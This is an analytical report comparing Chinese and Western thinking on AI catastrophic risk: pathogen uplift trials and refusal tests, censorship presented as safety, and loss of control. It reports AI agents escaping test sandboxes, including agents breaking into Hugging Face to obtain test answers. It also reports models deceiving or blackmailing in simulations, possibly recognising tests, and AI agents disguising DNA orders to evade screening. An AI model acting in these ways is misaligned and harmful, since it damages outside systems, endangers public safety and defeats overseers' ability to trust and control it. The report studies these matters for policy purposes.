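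This evidence is less independent than it looks. Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, who helped to build CnAISDA, have all signed IDAIS statements, and Yao also advises the international report. Even the outside observers overlap with the group, since Singer helped to write the international report and the head of Concordia AI signed the Shanghai statement. The overlap doesn't make them wrong, but it means that a few well-connected people account for much of the visible agreement.

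### What surveys show

A survey could show whether such people are typical. In the best-known one, from 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 people who had published at major AI conferences or in journals how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Half of them said 5 percent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

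AI Impacts had invited about 20,000 people, so roughly one in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI society, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them assumed an existential-risk perspective. If other sceptics did the same, the headline figure is too high. It also combines answers from researchers in many countries, so it can't show whether Chinese and Western researchers differ.

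Surveys suggest that people in China are more optimistic about AI than Americans are. In a 2022 Ipsos poll, 78 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, compared with 35 percent of Americans. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, published a survey of students at elite Chinese universities in which about 80 percent expected AI to do more good than harm and 7.5 percent expected the opposite. The students ranked AI last among several possible threats to humanity's existence. Yet 85 percent wanted government regulation of AI, and 61 percent thought that safe AI required cooperation between China and the United States.

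Someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still worry about a small chance of disaster, so these answers are weak evidence of how people view catastrophic risk. They do suggest that Chinese leaders face less public pressure over it than Western leaders. Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed people's minds.

The larger gap may be between governments and everyone else. Before one international AI meeting in the summer of 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that most groups ranked safety first. Only governments gave first place to capacity-building, which usually means helping poorer countries develop and use AI.

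### Whether Beijing listens to its scientists

Agreement among professors matters little if the Party ignores them. Singer and colleagues admire what CnAISDA's founders achieved, but they describe the group's position as a minority one among policymakers, who care mostly about growth. They think the government backed the association mainly to gain a place in global discussions.

The reply is that Chinese academics often carry policy ideas to the leadership, and some of the ideas can be traced in this case. Researchers at the national Zhongguancun Laboratory quoted the IDAIS Venice statement when they explained TC260's first Framework in a journal overseen by a government cybersecurity body. CAICT pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks when it asked Chinese companies how they were carrying out their commitments.

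The worry has clearly spread beyond the usual group. Zheng Nanning may be the most useful example, because he did not sign any of the first four IDAIS statements. He briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Three months later in Shanghai, in his first public remarks on frontier safety, he said that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond human prediction and control. Nobody outside the briefing knows whether he told the Politburo the same thing or whether its members agreed.

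Western scientists don't make policy either, and their governments don't always share their concerns. At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. China signed the summit's final statement, while the United States and Britain did not. The statement was mostly about developing AI, so China's signature isn't much evidence of Chinese concern about safety.

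### Censorship under the name of safety

A more serious objection, from China Media Project, is that much of what China calls AI safety is political control. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the December 2024 commitments also contributed to the 2025 national standard for generative AI. The standard requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. A key body in the drafting process helped write one set of sample questions, which treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity.

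China Media Project considers a state's use of AI to shape what people believe to be one of the catastrophic risks. It prompted three Chinese chatbots to recommend cultural preservation exchange programmes for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models listed none and produced praise for the government's work instead. Alibaba's model listed some but added official talking points. Zhipu's model also responded that there was "no such thing" as a democratisation process in Taiwan. Zhipu's chief executive had signed the IDAIS red lines the year before.

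This refutes any claim that the two sides mean the same thing by "safety", but it is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that they share a few specific fears. A model that helps someone grow a dangerous virus is as much a problem in Beijing as in London, and the two governments can test for that ability without agreeing about Taiwan. One of Qi's conditions for cooperation is that it should address particular high-risk uses and leave political values aside. The companies must also have known that their commitments covered more than censorship, because CAICT had referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks.

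But the objection still has force on two subjects, one of which is manipulation. The two sides probably disagree most here, because a Chinese regulator could classify accurate foreign reporting on Xinjiang as manipulation. A democratic government that signed a joint text on manipulation might find that it had endorsed censorship. GCSP's opinion article *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) nevertheless counts mass persuasion among four risks that "nobody disputes".

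The other objection is that priorities differ. The tests China requires before launch cover political content but not pathogens, so a company's safety staff will probably spend more of their time on political content. Zhang and colleagues see Chinese, European and American rules converging on similar procedures, such as tests before release and incident reports, but the Chinese rules still mainly cover content and security harms.

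### What conduct would count as evidence

Sceptics also point out that statements don't commit anyone to action. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence, consists almost entirely of quotations. Some are striking. In April 2026, for example, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe. But a government that wanted to look responsible while racing ahead with AI development would be happy for its scientists to say such things.

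Most of the remarks collected in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* come from Chinese-language events with Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them in English. This is a good answer to the charge that Chinese experts talk about AI risk only for foreigners. The paper's author accepts, though, that some experts may talk about safety partly to look like far-sighted members of a global elite.

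An institution's safety research is better evidence of concern than its leader's public statements, and the two don't always match. Huang Tiejun often speaks about the dangers of AI, but his academy hasn't produced much safety research. Zhou Bowen, who runs Shanghai AI Lab, says safety should advance as fast as capability, and the lab does some of China's best work on dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 it published a framework with warning levels and red lines for biological misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control, along with tests of 18 leading models.

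Companies could provide stronger evidence by publishing unflattering test results, or by delaying a model because it did badly on biology or control tests. The government could give CnAISDA a budget and its own testers, or require developers to set danger thresholds in advance, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. These steps would be more convincing than another statement because each involves some sacrifice.

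The sceptics would have a stronger case if the regulator blocked one model for its political answers but approved another that readily helped with pathogens, because it would then be hard to argue that Beijing shared the scientists' priorities. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did. This is only weak evidence for the sceptics, since a company may care about safety but lack the money or skill to build good safeguards.

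The same test applies in the West, where OpenAI paused work on Astra and Anthropic put off training its next model. Both companies gave up time in a close race. If a Chinese developer publicly did the same, it would be stronger evidence that both sides share the same worries than a sixth IDAIS declaration would.

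## Pathogen uplift: how each side measures it and guards against it

Researchers in China and the West have both tested how much AI models know about dangerous pathogens and how often the models refuse to help with them. Their findings are similar. Models now beat human experts on written questions about virology, and many answer requests they ought to refuse. It is much less clear how much models help a real person make a pathogen, and the best experiments on this are Western. Chinese and Western practices differ most in what happens after a bad test result.

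### How researchers measure uplift

The cheapest method is to give the model an exam. SecureBio, an American biosecurity group, produces the Virology Capabilities Test, in which each question comes with several statements about laboratory methods. A model gets credit for a question only if it picks every correct statement and no wrong ones. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the best models score about 52 percent, compared with about 22 percent for experts. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise finds that models outperform people with PhDs at writing experimental protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work.

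Exams measure how accurately a model answers questions, but they can't show whether a beginner would ask the right question, notice a wrong answer or have the manual skill to follow the advice.

In a refusal test, researchers send the model dangerous requests that it should decline and harmless ones that it should answer. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused every question about viruses would look safe, even though it would be useless to someone developing a vaccine. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) warns that ordinary terms from virology or toxicology can trigger a model's safeguards, and that a single refusal can ruin an AI agent's multi-step task. It also notes that such tests have no single correct answer. A low score may mean only that the developer and the testers disagree about which requests are too dangerous. A high score doesn't guarantee safety, because an attacker who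 keeps trying may still get through.

Trials with people come closest to measuring uplift itself. Organisers usually give one group a model and another group only the internet, set both the same task and compare the results. These trials cost far more than an exam. Organisers can't let volunteers make a real weapon, so they use a substitute, such as harmless laboratory work or a written plan.

### What the trials have found

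*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus, without being taught how. The organisers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 could use only ordinary websites.

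Four people with models (5.2 percent) finished the three core tasks, compared with five people (6.6 percent) without them. The models seemed to help a little with individual tasks and steps. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, although chance could explain the differences, and more of its members completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. By pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models lowered the chance of success, to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

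So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect on the whole process. But the result is evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could quickly turn a beginner into a capable virologist.

The effect on computer-based work is much larger. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, which seems to be a ratio of odds, since the percentages differ by a factor of about three and a half. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored about 5 percent without a model and 28 percent with one, slightly better than experts usually do.

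Planning an attack falls somewhere between answering questions and working in a laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested attack planning for Amazon with 527 participants, most of whom had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. They wrote plans for imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

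In biology, 45 people planned with the internet and then revised their plans with the model, another 45 used only the internet, and 49 had the model from the start. The researchers decided beforehand to count uplift as material only if the model improved a score by at least a tenth of its range, and by more than chance could explain, for both new and revised plans. The model did not meet this standard in biology, but it did for radiological weapons, which suggests that the method can detect uplift. After Amazon added safeguards and repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

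The standard for finding uplift is demanding, though. A model that helped people write a plan from scratch but not improve an existing one would have passed. Experts also judged the model's instruction to be at least as good as an expert's in 19 percent of the biology cases, so the lack of measured uplift doesn't mean the model knew little.

Only the smallest of these trials included a Chinese model. The American company Reflection AI wanted to know whether its new open-weight model, Beam, would add to the dangers already posed by Moonshot's Kimi K3. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to plan how to recreate a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56 points, which was about 85 percent of that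 group's total.

Reflection concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. Twenty people are too few to support this. The trial had no group that used only the internet, so it could compare the two models but not measure what either added. It also can't rule out that one untrained person in ten could produce a fairly good plan with Kimi K3, which would be worrying.

Two other points make these results less reassuring. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The laboratory trial is also becoming outdated. Chinese open-weight models follow the American frontier fairly closely, so the best downloadable models in late 2026 are probably more capable than the closed models that Hong and colleagues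 tested in mid-2025.

Newer models may also recognise when researchers are testing them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests this as a possible reason for a dip in Claude Opus 4.6's results. Anthropic's later Mythos model did better than three-quarters of the human participants in a biological design test. Anthropic treated this as an early sign of its next biological threshold, but not as enough evidence that Mythos had reached it.

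### What Chinese evaluators have found

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI wrote China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models, according to AI Safety in China. In 2025 the lab tested 18 models in seven areas, including biology and chemistry, and none crossed a red line. But in biology and chemistry, the lab couldn't rule out that most of them had crossed the yellow line, an early warning threshold. It said firmer claims would need more detailed study of the threats.

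The Western companies that Bengio and colleagues describe were in much the same position that year and added safeguards to their own models. The lab could not make the developers of the 18 models do the same.

The lab's February update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), continues this work and adds practical ways to reduce the risks. In August, Xu Jia, a researcher at the lab, appeared in *AI × Bio* (2026), a Tsinghua CISS podcast episode on how to go beyond refusal tests and measure the real uplift a user receives. Chinese researchers evidently know that refusal tests don't show how large that uplift is. The episode also covered a project called Intern-BioBreaker and what it reveals about safety evaluation.

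Concordia AI runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. It tracks models from 15 leading developers worldwide in four areas: hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In each area, a model gets a Capability Score from tests of potentially dangerous skills and a Safety Score from measures such as how often it refuses harmful requests. The platform's Risk Index reflects both scores, so a knowledgeable model with strong safeguards can have a low index, as the GPT and Claude families do. The index helps compare models and follow trends, but it doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to build a weapon.

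*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports the first results, for the third quarter of 2025. The highest Risk Index in biology had risen 38 percent in a year. Four models did better than human experts at finding faults in biological protocols. Safeguards were poor. In one set of harmful biology requests, only 15 percent of the models refused more than four-fifths of the requests, while 35 percent refused less than a fifth.

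Among Chinese developers' models, the indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose at first and then fell in biology, chemistry and hacking, while Tencent's Hunyuan models became much riskier in biology over the same year.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May that, by the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control had stagnated. Concordia launched a second version of the platform in July, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Risk could have risen despite better safeguards if the models' abilities grew faster than their safeguards. But some of the increase may come from changes to the platform, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the danger rose severalfold.

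### Chinese and American models on the same test

Reflection's report allows a more direct comparison, because the company gave the same biology tests to 13 open-weight models, eight of them Chinese. One of them, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, covers laboratory work with germs that worry biosecurity experts. Every model beat the 31 percent scored by human test-takers, even though these were experts answering only questions in their own fields. Beam scored highest, at 61 percent, and four Chinese models were within one percentage point of it.

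The models differed much more in how often they refused. Muse Glimmer refused 77 percent of the 398 high-risk requests in SecureBio's refusal test, Beam refused 65 percent and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B refused 61 percent. The other ten models, including all eight Chinese ones, each refused 36 percent or less.

Muse Glimmer, the strictest model in the same test, still answered at least 97.7 percent of the harmless requests. This gives little support to the argument, which a Chinese developer might make, that stricter refusals would get in the way of science.

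Reflection has an interest in making its competitors look careless, but two of the three AI models that judged the answers were Chinese. The result also fits an outside evaluation, cited by MacCarthy and Schonander, that found weak refusals in Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot's later models, K2.6 and K3, both refused little, so the weakness seems to have lasted through at least two more releases.

Weak refusals are not only a Chinese problem, however. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was in the same group.

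Tests of chatbots also miss the specialised models that scientists use to design proteins. AI Safety in China describes the SafeProtein project, in which researchers from three Chinese universities, Stanford and Princeton tried to get such models to reproduce harmful proteins despite their safety filters. They succeeded in up to 70 percent of attempts. The project is a small example of Chinese and American scientists working together on a biological danger while their governments argue about chips. A team at Zhejiang University has developed a training method that makes protein models less likely to produce harmful proteins while keeping the models useful.

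### How much attention officials pay

Biological risk has been one of the main thresholds in Western companies' frameworks from early on, and signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must assess it if their models pose systemic risk. Chinese officials took up the subject later and have written less about it.

The State Council's arms control white paper of November 2025 linked AI to chemical risks but not to biological ones. AI Safety in China describes it as probably the first policy document issued directly by the central government to single out AI's chemical risks.

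This omission is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks, because TC260 had listed biological weapons in its Framework two months earlier. According to the Carnegie Endowment, TC260 also saw new ethical risks in biology and genetics as biological information becomes easier to obtain. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, had warned that July about the misuse of AI for biological weapons. By September 2026, when TC260 published the third version of its Framework, China's AI regulator had also flagged the combination of AI and biology.

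Chinese scholars outside computer science have taken up the subject too. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, argues in an academic journal that AI can make it easier to obtain and reconstruct dangerous biological materials, especially when someone has removed a model's safeguards. She criticizes the Biological Weapons Convention for having no binding way to verify compliance, and wants the United Nations to lead cooperation. President Trump and a senior State Department official have separately supported using AI to verify the treaty. AI Safety in China describes this as possible common ground, although O'Hanlon's doubts about verification also apply to this idea.

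Chinese officials are paying more attention to these risks, but they have given developers few instructions. When a regulator flags a risk, it doesn't tell developers which test to run or how bad a result would have to be to stop a release.

### Safeguards outside the model

Someone who uses a model to help make a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and somewhere to work, and governments can regulate each of these. Such controls are attractive because they apply no matter which model the person used.

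Biosecurity experts discuss DNA synthesis screening more than any other control. Laboratories routinely order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. Suppliers that screen orders compare each one with the genetic sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is.

A 2024 White House framework required scientists with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. His AI Action Plan that July called for enforcement instead of reliance on suppliers' own assurances, and for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. Conditions on federal research funding don't cover buyers who receive none. The European Commission went further in December 2025 with its proposed Biotech Act, which would legally require sellers to screen, but would bind them only once the European Parliament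 and the member states adopt it.

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, restricts work on highly dangerous pathogens to approved high-containment laboratories and requires buyers of certain listed equipment or biological agents to register. It doesn't explicitly require suppliers to screen every DNA order, but some do so anyway. GenScript, a large supplier with extensive operations in Nanjing, belongs to an international consortium whose members have agreed to screen orders.

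The three systems are closer on laboratory rules. The United States also requires laboratories to register before holding the most dangerous pathogens, and it vets the people who handle them. EU law sets containment measures to protect workers and leaves much of laboratory security to member states. Qi Haotian's concern about poorly supervised laboratories is therefore more about how well inspectors apply the rules than whether rules exist.

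Reflection tested whether AI agents could disguise a DNA order to get past screening software, and the best of the 13 models averaged 46 percent of the available marks. The test used only ten sequences, AI models did the grading, and nobody ordered any DNA, so the result doesn't show that the agents would have fooled a real supplier. Still, it suggests that governments shouldn't rely on screening to make up for models that refuse few dangerous requests.

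### Belief, testing or enforcement

Chinese and Western specialists seem to largely agree about the danger. Shanghai AI Lab, Concordia AI and Xiao Xi describe it in terms that a Western biosecurity expert would recognise. Officials differ more, but the gap has narrowed since 2025. A Chinese official who still considered biology a low priority could cite Hong and colleagues' trial, and that argument is reasonable as long as nobody has repeated the trial with newer models.

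Chinese exams and refusal tests cover much the same ground as Western ones. The main gap is in trials with people. All the trials described here come from the West, and the only one to include a Chinese model had 20 participants and was run by a competitor of the model's developer. Both sides would benefit from a trial in a Chinese laboratory, with Chinese models and users who ask their questions in Chinese. But better measurement alone wouldn't make any developer improve its safeguards.

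The largest gap is in enforcement. The CAC can keep a model off the Chinese market, but the standard behind its filing process does not cover pathogens. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI can publish a poor result but have no power to delay a release. Developers can probably do more when they choose to, since Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that Kimi had curbed cyber offence.

Western enforcement is uneven too. The European Commission can act against a provider that neglects biological risk, but American federal law sets no minimum refusal rate. Nvidia released a model that refused about as rarely as the Chinese models.

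Weak enforcement in one country can also lower standards in another. Reflection decided that Beam was safe enough to release partly by comparing it with open models already available to download, most of them Chinese. By that reasoning, every poorly guarded model makes the next one easier to justify, in either country. The CAC could address this without a new law by adding pathogen questions to the tests Chinese companies must already pass before launch.

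## Loss of control: how likely it is and whether development should slow

Specialists in China and the West mean much the same thing by pathogen uplift, but people on both sides use "loss of control" for at least three different things, so it is hard to tell how much the two sides disagree about the danger. In early December 2026, senior Chinese scientists at a forum in Hong Kong rejected American calls to slow frontier AI development. But they accepted that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement, which most worries the Americans who made those calls.

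### Three meanings

In its mildest sense, loss of control means that an AI agent malfunctions while doing its job. It might delete the wrong files or send a customer's data to a stranger, but its owner can switch it off once somebody notices.

In a more serious sense, loss of control means that a system evades the restraints or monitoring people have put on it, for example by leaving a sealed test environment. People can still stop it, but only if they find out in time.

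In its most serious sense, loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can ever correct or stop them.

The May 2026 policy on agents is the closest thing China has to a rule on loss of control, and it mostly concerns malfunctions. It uses the term "operational loss of control". According to The Standard, it says developers must get better at recovering from improper behaviour, which is possible only while people are still in charge. The CAC official Wang Lihong was referring to evasion when she warned about models that bypass sandboxes. TC260's Framework covers all three meanings of loss of control, including a future AI that competes with people for control.

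Chinese leaders also use "loss of control" more loosely, in a sense that could apply equally to other technologies such as gene editing. In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang warned of "losing control of technology" if governance failed to keep up, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*.

Western laws on loss of control are mainly about evasion. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. The EU's Code of Practice covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, a loss that could become permanent.

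The American company essays are about lasting loss of control, but their evidence comes from cases of evasion. Amodei starts with a real break-in by a swarm of agents and imagines a more capable swarm taking over much of the internet. Much of the dispute about slowing development is over whether lasting loss of control can be inferred from such cases.

The Chinese phrase "human control" is also ambiguous. Lee (2026), who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, asks in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* whose control Xi Jinping has in mind. Lee argues that Americans debate safety against speed, while the Chinese mainly debate control against speed. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, listed six kinds of AI risk, starting with political security. He feared that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could set off unrest. An AI system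 that made such a video would be obeying its user, so the danger would come from who controlled it.

### The incidents of July and August 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI (2026) explained it had been measuring how well its models could hack, using GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype. It had deliberately made them less likely to refuse and left out the filters that its public products use. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models found a way out. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

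Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its staff analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions and found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) gives a longer timeline, in which by the time of the attack the agents had roamed the internet for over four days and one had been inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half.

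The incident was evasion, not lasting loss of control, because people could shut the agents out once they noticed the agents' activity. OpenAI had told the models to hack, though not to hack Hugging Face, so the incident is weaker evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. But developers need tests like this one to learn what a model can do, and they will keep running them on stronger models.

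In July Anthropic disclosed three similar cases, in which Claude models reached the internet from the test environments of outside firms and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. UK AISI separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a hacking test, according to Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything*.

In August, a Chinese model, Kimi K3, also escaped a sandbox and reached information outside it, according to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshots AI model breaks out of testing environment researchers say*. The American company Frontier Security discovered the escape, though news stories often link it to UK AISI, which had developed the test environment. The escape was not very sophisticated. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* reports that the model exploited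 a mistake in how the sandbox had been set up.

UK AISI's own published finding on Kimi K3, made jointly with CAISI, was about how well the model could hack. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. UK AISI and CAISI also found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Together, the two findings suggest that a model can get out of a badly built sandbox well before it can hack as well as the best models.

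### What each side concluded

OpenAI concluded that safety and security had to keep pace with capability. It tightened its infrastructure, which slowed research, and restricted access to the prototype. By the end of November it had also asked about a quarter of its production engineers to focus on safety, according to Xataka's *Anthropic y OpenAI dicen haber levantado el pie del acelerador*.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, called such incidents "warning shots" and thought they made agreements among American companies more realistic. But he didn't expect those agreements to prevent a global race, and said preventing one might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities (Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?*).

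Chinese officials drew a narrower lesson about security. Wang called for vigilance against models that attack outside systems, and Chen described American models as a threat to China's infrastructure. Neither suggested that Chinese companies should slow down.

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that American companies were debating, and said Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could feel it. Catherine Thorbecke of Bloomberg quotes him and disagrees in her column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (The Korea Times, 2026).

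Kimi K3's escape is evidence against Xu's view, because K3 is a Chinese model some way behind the frontier. A DeepSeek paper co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also counts against it, warning that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy". Xu is probably right that a weaker model would do less damage after escaping. But China is trying to spread agents through its economy very quickly. Lee notes that the government wants adoption of agents and other AI devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and mild failures could become common at that scale.

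### How likely is a catastrophe?

The most quoted estimate comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He wrote in September that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He also said that current models posed a low risk, but that Anthropic had no plan yet to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem (Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*).

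The table sets his estimate beside some other views, most of which don't include a number.

| Who | View | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade, low risk from current models | Personal judgement that capability may outrun alignment |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Half gave 5 percent or more to extinction or permanent disempowerment | Personal judgements from about one in seven of those invited |
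| Catherine Thorbecke, Bloomberg | Distrusts talk of all-powerful AI, but wants the US and China to slow the race | Recent incidents with agents |
| Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Extinction is a risk in both the short and the long term | Nobody has given superintelligence a practical reason to protect people |
| Huang Tiejun, Beijing Academy of AI | AI that matches people in general arrives around 2045, and stronger defences are the right response | Trends in computing and in copying the brain |
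| CAICT, 2025 | Very severe but unlikely in the near term | The technology doesn't exist yet |
| Gong Ke, a Chinese AI policy expert | Manageable | AI is an engineering system that people built |

Hubinger's post didn't include a calculation. Evidence for this kind of worry includes experiments in which models deceived people or tried blackmail in simulated settings. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out that these were controlled tests and don't show an immediate threat of extinction. However, the models that attacked Hugging Face were also supposed to be in a controlled test.

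Hubinger considers today's models low-risk and worries about systems that don't exist yet, so he clearly doesn't think the 10 percent chance over ten years is spread evenly at about 1 percent a year. A Chinese official who says today's AI is manageable is therefore not contradicting him.

The larger difference is over when much more capable systems will arrive. Huang expects AI to match people in general ability only after the decade that worries Hubinger has ended. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds that Huang gave roughly the same date in 2015 and in 2024. Models improved enormously between those years, which is some reason to doubt a forecast that hardly changed.

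Several Chinese scientists are more worried than the bottom rows of the table suggest. According to MIRI, Andrew Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Zhang Bo argues that a machine can't become intelligent while completely obeying human control, because intelligence needs some freedom and initiative. If he's right, better engineering won't eliminate the risk of losing control.

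Western doubters often rely on arguments about motives or politics. President Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit China, a claim that doesn't address how likely a catastrophe is. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) agreed that a catastrophe would devastate both the United States and China but disagreed about how likely one was.

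Nobody can currently show that 10 percent is a better estimate of the risk of losing control of AI than 1 percent. But even a 1 percent risk would give officials good reason to act, so it is more useful to ask whether slowing development would reduce the risk, and by how much compared with other measures.

### The argument in Hong Kong

The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore organised the forum, which took place within days of the American essays of 30 November. The Free Press Journal summarises the discussion from a South China Morning Post report.

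"Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. He thought regulators shouldn't hold back progress over any single worry and should concentrate on making AI trustworthy. But he would allow restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or independently rewrite their goals.

A regulator would find Gao's test hard to apply. In July, OpenAI's agents plainly went beyond the limits of their assignment, but they did so by pursuing their assigned goal much too hard, without rewriting it. The word "could" also makes the test too broad, because developers often discover what a frontier model can do only after training it, so almost any frontier model could exceed its design. But if regulators act only on models that have already exceeded their design, they will always act after an incident.

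Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said evidence and market forces should determine the pace of AI development, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules haven't stopped innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting.

Aviation is a good model for the milder kinds of loss of control. Airlines and investigators learn from near misses as well as crashes, and AI companies could learn in the same way when agents leave their sandboxes. But the comparison supports more restraint than Gong seems to want. An airliner can't carry paying passengers until a regulator has certified the design, however strong the demand. Regulators also ground whole fleets. In March 2019, China was the first country to ground Boeing's 737 MAX, after two crashes had killed 346 people.

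The comparison with aviation works less well for lasting loss of control. Engineers made aviation safe partly by learning from disasters, each of which the world could survive. They can also calculate a wing's maximum load before anyone flies the aircraft, but nobody can yet do the equivalent for a frontier model.

Xue Lan, the Tsinghua scholar who moderated the session, cautioned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. This is the most awkward point for both Gao and Gong, and if Xue is right, Gao's test may fail when it is needed. Xue also said that recursive self-improvement had already begun. Yet he leaned towards stronger oversight of models' behaviour rather than slower development, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

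These two positions are compatible if overseers can catch a model soon after it crosses a limit and undo the damage. They are also consistent with Xue's earlier work on "agile governance", which relies on light, frequently revised rules and cooperation with companies. In *Agile Governance*, Kuo interviewed him about the "pacing problem", the lag between a new technology and the rules for it. Xue wants to close this gap by speeding up regulation, while Amodei would do so mainly by slowing AI development.

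### A test for dangerous systems or a speed limit for all of them

Amodei's speed limit, a wait of 60 to 90 days, would apply to every powerful new model, whether or not anyone had found a fault in it. Its main advantage over Gao's test is that it doesn't depend on identifying dangerous models in advance. Gao objects to its main drawback, which is that it would also delay harmless models.

Gao's test and Amodei's law overlap more than the speeches suggest. An AI system that builds its successor may be able to shape the successor's goals, which is close to rewriting its own. If regulators read Gao's test broadly, they might restrict much the same activity as Amodei's law would, but a narrow reading would restrict almost nothing until something went wrong.

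In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI safety to the brakes of a car on a highway, without which the driver can't accelerate with confidence, Concordia AI reported. Gao and Gong have in mind something like braking when the driver sees a hazard, whereas a speed limit is for hazards the driver may see too late.

A waiting period doesn't guarantee safety either. If a model can hide its capabilities, testers may miss them even after 90 days of testing. The wait is useful only if people spend it on work they couldn't have done as well before the model was finished.

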